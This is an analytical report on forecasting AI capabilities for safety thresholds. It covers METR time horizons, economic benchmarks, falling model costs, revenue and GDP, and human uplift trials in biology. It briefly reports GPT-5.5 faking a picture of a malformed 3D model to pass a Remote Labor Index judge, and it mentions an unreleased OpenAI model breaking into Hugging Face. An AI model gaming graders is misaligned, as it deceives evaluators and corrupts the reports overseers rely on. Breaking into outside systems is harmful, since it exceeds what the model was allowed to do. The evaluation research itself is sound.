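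On 8 May METR added a time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95 percent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. If a company had promised new safeguards at 32 hours, it could not have told from this estimate whether the model had already passed that level or was still nearly eight months short of it. Opus 4.6's interval is even wider, at more than 14 months of progress.

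The intervals are wide because the collection has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, a handful of failures determines where the curve crosses 50 percent. Long tasks are also more likely than short ones to have human completion times that were estimated instead of measured.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people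 about a working week, and that horizons still double every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below the revised figure of 100. But this doesn't settle either forecast, because both concerned an older kind of task than those in the new collection. A forecaster who uses time horizons should name the version of the task collection, just as one who uses a safety framework should name the version of the policy.

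Kwa and colleagues also forecast when models would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, a level at which they might do great economic good or cause a catastrophe. Their central estimate was mid-2029. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven months at the current pace and 14 at the old one. Even at the slower pace, models would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

### How much depends on the analysis

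In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other shapes of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
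| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5 to 10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0 to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) |

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures can raise their 50 percent horizons by flattening the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length, so the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

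Errors in task lengths are large. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts by contractors fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that four in five expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed lengths. Some are listed at 20 hours only because a contractor worked unusually slowly or an expert guessed too high, and this inflates the horizons of the best models.

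Some corrections raise the results. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

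The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Kwa and colleagues had already explained that they trusted the trend more than any single horizon estimate because a collection that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the trend unchanged. At the recent pace, the same 2.3-fold error in every model's horizon would shift a forecast date by about five months.

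However, an error that affects only the long tasks could change the trend. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who would finish them faster than typical professionals. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

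Hours can be compared as ratios, but some doublings of the time horizon may require a bigger improvement in a model than others. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the models and comparing that with how long the task takes humans. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better.

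Difficulty hardly rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range the line relating difficulty to task length was close to straight. A model whose time horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

This mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the old and new estimates nearly coincide. The difficulty for forecasters is that nobody knows the shape beyond a day, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. If tasks of one day and one week turned out to be almost equally hard for models, the best model could go from one to the other within a single release. A safety team that expected nearly three doublings between them, or about 11 months of warning, would get hardly any. (A working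 week is five working days, which is 2.3 doublings, but the point is the same with nine months.)

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be partly an ability index labeled in hours, which would explain why its trend persists through so many changes to the details.

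### Where the exponential comes from

Some critics suspect that METR's method creates the exponential trend in time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many tasks between 1 and 2 hours as between 2 and 4. If the share of these tasks that models solve rises by a few percentage points each year, the measured time horizon will keep doubling even though the score rises linearly.

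A METR staff member, speaking personally, accepted much of this description. In this account, the exponential trend comes from the combination of logarithmically spread task lengths and a steady rise in models' average scores on those tasks. It does not depend on the S-shaped curve, since many other curves give the same trend. Models also consistently score lower on longer tasks, so a single number can summarise their results.

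The spacing of task lengths in a collection can change the shape of a score trend without changing the time horizons. Suppose a collection has tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and three successive models can do every task up to 2, 4 and 8 minutes respectively, but none longer. They score 2, 3 and 4 out of 6, so their scores rise in a straight line. If the collection instead has 32 tasks, one for each whole minute from 1 to 32, the same models score 2, 4 and 8 out of 32, and their scores curve upwards. Their horizons are 2, 4 and 8 minutes in both cases.

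So the spread of task lengths affects the shape of the score curve but does not produce the doubling in time horizons. We cannot tell from the data whether scores or hours better reflect danger, because danger depends on what a model could do with tasks of each length.

The choice of tasks at each length matters more. If designers pick both two-hour and four-hour tasks from the areas where developers concentrate their training, the trend will describe those areas and may not hold elsewhere.

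### Messy work and other fields

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But model performance improved at a similar rate on the cleaner and messier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau.

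If that pattern holds, messiness delays progress by a fixed amount of time, which a forecaster could add to a forecast for clean tasks. For example, if models could only do messy tasks an eighth as long as the clean tasks they can do, they would be three doublings behind on messy tasks, or a year at four months per doubling.

How testers grade the work makes a similar difference. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which fits its finding that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass such tests. In the November tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

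Time horizons differ by much more outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon in hours has little meaning in fields where task length barely predicts which tasks models will get right, even if the models are improving. Nguyen and Fithian note that this was true of METR's tasks that involve understanding video.

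Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between model performance on tests and in real work is enormous and growing. Naam compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, with data OpenAI and Google have published on how models perform in the companies' own research work. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

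The comparison is indirect because the 26.7 hours was converted from another unit rather than measured, and it describes the best model available from any company. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when both sides use the same company's models. Another objection, which Naam addresses, is that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which would cut the 80 percent horizon in the earlier example from about 3 hours to under 1.5. If a fifth are impossible, a model has to succeed at all the others to reach 80 percent.

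Impossible requests could therefore explain part of the gap, perhaps a large part if they are common. They explain the slow growth less easily, unless a model is already close to the limit they impose. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of a researcher's work when forecasting automated research. It is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker can choose clean tasks with a clear test of success, such as whether a program got into a network.

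### Continuous and expenditure horizons

METR's current method reduces each attempt to a pass or a fail. This discards information when a task has a graded score and leaves nothing to measure once models pass every task. A METR review of capability measures defines two possible replacements. Both use *s*_H(*x*), the score a person reaches after spending *x*, and *s*_A(*x*), the score a model reaches after spending the same amount. *x* can be time or money, as long as the unit is the same for both.

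The continuous time horizon gives a model one fixed budget, *b*, and asks how much a person would have to spend to match the result:

continuous horizon = *s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*b*))

The expenditure horizon compares the two at every budget. It is the largest amount at which the model still does at least as well as a person who spends the same:

expenditure horizon = sup{*x* ≥ 0 : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)}

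Here "sup" means the upper limit of the set. METR introduced this measure in July 2026 and applied it to the task of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Models tend to do better than people on small budgets because they work fast, while people gain more from extra time.

Consider a task in which the aim is to make a program run faster, the score is the speed-up, and a person costs $100 an hour:

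| Spending | Person's speed-up | Model's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $400 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $1,600 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $6,400 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The expenditure horizon is $1,600, the spending level at which the scores are equal. The continuous horizon depends on the model's budget. With $400 the model reaches a score of 2.5, which takes a person about 8 hours on the same curve. With $6,400 it reaches 3.5, which takes a person 32 hours. If the pass mark were set at 16 hours of human work, we would learn only that the model passed with the larger budget and failed with the smaller one.

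The continuous horizon gets more information out of each task, so testers need fewer tasks, but they have to measure people's results at many points instead of one. The expenditure horizon also accounts for gains from larger budgets, but it becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. In the table, every fourfold increase in spending adds 1.0 to the person's speed-up and 0.5 to the model's. If it added 0.8 to the model's, the expenditure horizon would be about $100,000. At 0.9, it would be about $100 million, so a small measurement error could change the answer a thousandfold.

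Now suppose a new model reaches speed-ups of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on the four budgets and stays ahead of people however much either spends. The curves never cross, so the expenditure horizon is infinite for this model and every better one. The continuous horizon remains usable for longer. With $400 the new model reaches 4.0, which takes a person 64 hours. With $6,400 it reaches 6.0, which would take a person 1,024 hours if the human curve continued that far, but nobody has timed people for that long. If no person could reach 6.0, the continuous horizon would be undefined.

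The review recommends no single replacement, but notes that the ratio of human to model cost at a fixed score remains useful in this situation. In the example, a speed-up of 4.0 costs $6,400 when a person produces it and $400 when the model does, a ratio of 16. This ratio is similar to a measure of money saved relative to human labour, which is an economic unit.

METR already relies on tests of this kind. In September 2026, it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). It based this judgment mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT task and on information from Anthropic.

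### Where time horizons stand on the four tests

Time horizons track some thresholds much better than others. METR's tasks resemble parts of AI research and cyberattacks, but none of them involves growing a virus or obtaining a dangerous chemical, so they cannot show when a model crosses a biological threshold. How well time horizons track automated AI research depends on how much of the work has checkable results. Poor judgement holds a model back when it has to choose a research direction, but matters much less when it has to reduce the cost of training and can measure that cost after every attempt.

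Time horizons have no upper limit in theory, but long ones are expensive to measure. Timing three people on a single 167-hour task would cost about $50,000 at $100 an hour, and a collection of 30 such tasks would cost $1.5 million. Skilled people are also increasingly reluctant to do long software tasks without AI help, and a time recorded with that help doesn't show how long the task takes a person working alone. The new collection has raised the ceiling on what can be measured, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, they would reach a ceiling four times as high only about seven months later.

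METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private to guard against gaming, but the public ones can still affect a model's measured time horizon. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar work elsewhere. But a handful of tasks raised the result by the equivalent of about three months of progress, and a developer that did train on them could have produced the same increase.

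The trend in time horizons is more useful as an early warning than the individual measurements. METR does not measure every model, and by August 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A safety team that waited for a measurement might never get one for the model it was worried about. The doubling time is available in advance and is fairly stable across different analyses, so the team can use it to decide when to start building safeguards. The team still needs a test of the dangerous task itself to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

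## Forecasting economic value

A task that takes a skilled person 16 hours costs an employer 16 hours' pay, so forecasters can easily move from hours to money. But "economic value" can mean four things: the share of paid work that a model does acceptably in a test, the money it saves compared with human labour, the revenue its developer earns, and its effect on a country's output. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) arranges data on AI's impact as a waterfall, from capability down through users' productivity, adoption and usage to hiring and wages. Data from further down arrive later and depend more on things other than the model.

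### Success at paid work

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built another test, the Remote Labor Index, from projects that clients had commissioned on a freelancing website. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests.

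| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Who set them | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average, drawing on their own work | Freelancers, who supplied old projects and the work they had delivered |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
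| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who do not know which work is the model's | People told to think like a reasonable client |
| What counts as success | The model's work wins or ties | The model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), but 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A forecaster could therefore say that the model matches professionals on most paid work or on hardly any, depending on the test.

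The kind of output probably explains much of this gap, since language models handle documents better than animation or 3D modelling. Project length seems to matter less, because models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that take people longer. They fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long coding jobs in minutes. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon can't summarise these results.

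The top GDPval score rose quickly, from 47.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 in the first results in 2025 to 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the latest official record. The September launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists other tests of professional work but not GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis still uses the GDPval tasks, but it compares models with each other and reports Elo ratings. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. These ratings include no human competitor, so they don't measure how often either model reaches a professional's standard.

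Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Claude Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's page now lists it as 15.8 percent, or 38 projects. Better testing may account for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Models now get up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent critiques their work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out.

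Both tests can produce a score within weeks of a model's release, but human judging takes a lot of labor. Judging one model in GDPval's first round took about 2,000 hours, because each of the 220 tasks needed nine comparisons and a comparison took more than an hour on average. An automated judge would be faster, but the Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score from human judges. It still ranked the models correctly, so it could show which model is better but not whether a model has reached a given level.

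Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a job. Both tests supply the necessary information in a single request, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files matter. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request left out some of the context. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their working time delegating and checking as models reach high scores.

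### Money saved compared with human labour

A test score leaves out what the work cost. Human-relative expenditure saving compares the model's bill with what a person would charge for an equally good result:

saving = max over *x* ≥ 0 of [*s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*x*)) − *x*]

As before, *s*_A(*x*) is the model's score on a budget of *x*, and *s*_H⁻¹ converts that score into the budget a person would need to reach it. The formula gives the largest gap between these two budgets before the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people catch up with the model.

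Take the earlier example of making a program run faster, with a person who costs $100 an hour:

| Spending on the model | Speed-up | Cost of the same speed-up from a person | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2.0 | $400 | $300 |
| $400 | 2.5 | $800 | $400 |
| $1,600 | 3.0 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $6,400 | 3.5 | $3,200 | −$3,200 |

The largest saving is $400, but it would change with prices even if the model's abilities stayed the same. If people charged $50 an hour instead, the largest saving would fall to $100, achieved by spending $100 on the model. If running the model cost a thirteenth as much, the largest saving would rise to $5,200, assuming that both curves continue beyond the table.

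The formula also assumes the client knows the quality of the result. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a more realistic procedure, in which a professional tries the model, checks its work and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the professional's own work costs $400, the model costs $2 and checking costs $60. The expected cost is $62 plus $400 times the chance that the model fails. If the model succeeds half the time, the procedure saves an average of $138 per task. It loses money if the model succeeds less than 15.5 percent of the time.

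The saving from using a model depends on the task, the wage and the model's price, so there is no single current figure. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate. Clients originally paid about $600 per project, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158, the share of projects it completed acceptably), which is more than the freelancer charged. Many projects probably cost less than the limit, and a client who knew in advance which ones the model could do would save at least $450 on each of those. Testers can make these estimates as soon as they have the test results, because they already know what the freelancer charged and what the model cost.

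### The falling cost of a fixed ability

The price of running models changes fast enough to need its own forecast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) looked for the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall of roughly 725-fold according to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. That is much faster than the average rate of 13-fold a year, at which the price would have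 fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at 5 to 10 times a year, and cites an earlier estimate of only about threefold on one mathematics exam.

Falling cost matters for misuse even if the best models stop improving, because it raises the number of attempts a criminal can afford. Suppose an attack by a model costs $1,000 and works against one target in 200. A criminal with $10,000 can attack 10 targets and has a 5 percent chance of at least one success. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, the same money pays for 130 attacks, and the chance rises to 48 percent. Repeated attacks on one target would help much less, since a model's attempts at the same task usually end the same way.

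Lower prices also increase the number of people who can afford an attack. An operation that costs $1 million today, which a government or a large gang could afford, would cost about $6,000 after two years at this rate. Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 October) cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

Developers can also eventually lose control over who uses cheaper models, because they can't monitor or block someone who runs a model at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Defenders benefit from lower prices too, and Cunningham cites research suggesting that more investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. But a safety team can't assume that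 investment is already high enough to favor defenders.

### Company revenue

Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period, as recorded in its accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, which draws on a securities filing.

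The filing came out on 2 November, about a month after the quarter ended, but the full delay between finishing a model and reporting its sales is longer. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, the first full quarter of sales ends in June, and the company publishes its accounts around the start of August. Safeguards triggered by that sales figure would start seven months after the model was ready.

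Revenue growth is also a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, yet the record on Epoch AI's capability index rose much faster than its trend between July and November. Many things besides capability could slow revenue growth, including competition and a shortage of computers to serve customers.

### National output

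Economists usually estimate AI's effect on output by comparing the real economy with a simulated one in which some part of the AI boom never happened. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) does this with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Spending on data centres and their equipment rose above its earlier trend from mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman estimates that this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

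Imports explain most of the difference between the spending and its effect. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, and imports don't count as domestic output. A year earlier, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported a Furman calculation that used a different method and gave a very different impression. It found that the US economy had barely grown when data centres and related technology were excluded. But removing a category of investment from the accounts doesn't show what would have happened without that investment.

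Furman's 0.3 percent also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, so it would be the same if the new computers did nothing useful. Furman believes such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects so far, and attributes the recent rise in US productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, seven of which showed no evidence of it as of May.

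Output figures take a long time to settle. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reported on 27 November that new data had raised estimates of AI investment and AI-related imports for the quarter that ended in September. Effects on productivity can take much longer to appear, because firms have to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this took years or decades with electricity and computers.

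Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while the whole data-centre boom had raised US output by about 0.3 percent. Both can be true because the US economy is so large. Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion a year, so the company's $17 billion a quarter would be about 0.2 percent of GDP even if every dollar counted towards US output. Another twelvefold rise would take Anthropic's revenue to 2.4 percent of today's GDP. A forecaster who tracked only output might therefore see little effect from AI until AI companies were many times larger than they are now.

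Forecasts of output also vary much more than forecasts of capability usually do. Cunningham cites two academic estimates of AI's contribution to growth, 0.06 percent and 1 percent a year, which effectively assume that AI won't improve. Another forecast assumes that AI will improve and has GDP tripling in 15 years, or growth of about 7.6 percent a year.

### The case for money and the case against

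Revenue has no maximum, so it can keep growing after a company's models have passed every exam. It is also hard to fake when auditors check the accounts. And it reflects usefulness outside tests, because businesses are unlikely to keep paying for a model that does well on benchmarks but can't do their work. These advantages over benchmark scores matter most to someone who suspects that the scores are inflated.

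However, revenue depends on price as well as ability. Suppose a company sells a million tasks a month at $10 each. Competition then cuts the price to a thirteenth of that, and customers buy five times as many tasks. Monthly revenue falls from $10 million to $3.8 million, although the model is no less capable. Slow adoption and regulatory approval, as in medicine, can also keep revenue low.

The most serious objection is that a model kept inside a laboratory earns nothing. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no paying customers, and a model that speeds up its developer's own research might not have any either. Even after release, safeguards can prevent a model's dangerous abilities from earning revenue. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, but the version OpenAI launched refuses to create working exploits, so customers couldn't buy the ability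 that triggered the threshold.

### Economic units and the four tests

Economic units correspond poorly to most risk thresholds. The three developers' frameworks don't define thresholds by revenue or economic output, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index was designed to measure how much AI helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The cost of completing a specific dangerous task is more relevant, because it affects how many people could attempt the task and how often.

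GDPval scores are approaching their maximum, so the benchmark can measure little further progress, while Remote Labor Index scores still have plenty of room to rise. National output has no upper limit, but AI's effects on it are hard to detect while they are small.

Audits make false revenue harder to report, but a company can still sell below cost to attract customers or keep its best model for internal use. Models can also game tests of paid work. For one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it, so a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

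Revenue and output come too late to provide warning of a dangerous ability before models have it. Once an expensive model has shown the ability, falling costs can give useful lead time. Suppose a test finds that a model can complete a certain attack for $100,000, and a safety team expects widespread misuse once the price reaches $1,000. If the price falls 13-fold a year, that will take about 22 months. If it falls fivefold a year, it will take about 34. The price trend comes from mathematics, science and games, so the team should repeat the attack test every few months with cheaper models and use the rate it measures instead.

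## Forecasting uplift to misuse from controlled trials

Several thresholds concern uplift, the extra that people achieve with a model's help. Measuring uplift takes an experiment on people, because testing the model alone shows only what the model can do. In its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls realistic simulations of this kind the most direct measure of risk widely available. These simulations are also slow and expensive, which makes uplift the hardest unit to forecast.

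### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the design and results. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. All of them had four hours of training in using language models.

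An independent statistician then divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, patience and every other trait, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the models.

Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the filters worked. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together, so the scorers couldn't tell whose work they were judging. The participants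 couldn't be blinded in the same way, because they knew whether they were using a chatbot.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its answers.

### Points, ratios and days

Suppose a share *p*₀ of people succeed without the model and a share *p*₁ succeed with it. The absolute difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points, and the risk ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀. The same model can look very helpful on one measure and barely helpful on the other:

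| Task | Without model | With model | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Easy | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 | 2.7 |

If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 30 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easy one, although the risk ratio is three times as high on the hard one. Expected harm depends on the number of extra successes, and therefore on the absolute difference in success rates.

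Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no unit, so it can be compared across tasks scored on different scales. The ratio is infinite when someone succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. This warning is unreliable in small trials. If the model is useless, everyone has a 5 percent chance of success, and each group has 20 people, there is still a 23 percent chance of an infinite ratio.

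The odds ratio, in the last column, compares *p* / (1 − *p*) between the groups, and readers often mistake it for the risk ratio. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as almost five times more likely. If 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 20 percent succeeded with AI, four times the rate. If 40 percent of the internet group succeeded, it would mean that 76 percent succeeded with AI, less than twice the rate.

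Time saved can also mislead, because some people never finish. Suppose ten people work without a model for up to 40 days, and two of them finish, both on day 20. With a model, the same two finish on day 10 and three others finish on day 38. The average among those who finish rises from 20 days to about 27, so the model appears to slow people down. Counting everyone who doesn't finish as taking 40 days gives averages of 36 days without the model and 33.4 with it, a saving of 2.6 days. Active Site's comparison of completion times counts participants who didn't finish this way.

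### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (its power). Distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one requires an *n* of 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 people in each group. The imaginary trial of science graduates used earlier to define a threshold had only 100 in each group, so it would miss a real doubling about half the time.

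Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That raises the requirement to about 325 people in each group. However, their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase. A trial designed to detect a rise from 10 to 50 percent needs fewer than 30 people in each group, even at 95 percent power, but it would detect a doubling less than one time in five.

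### Biology in the laboratory and on a computer

Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than planned. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

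This result is more informative in percentage points than as a ratio. A rough interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The trial makes that 15-point gain implausible, but it can't exclude a doubling, Anthropic's warning level. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the internet group's success rate, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate would have required about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

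The trial found signs that AI models helped people make partial progress. More people with models succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3, though the difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). They also reached that goal about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, estimated that people with models succeeded 1.42 times as often on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A threshold based on completed work would miss this partial progress, which may show that models are getting close to helping people complete the work.

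Models of the same generation helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The study reports novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, novices without them 5.1 percent, and experts without them 22.2 percent.

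The obvious explanation for the contrast is that written questions resemble the benchmarks on which models already excel, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to spot what has gone wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. On one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, models gave no advantage, probably because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper.

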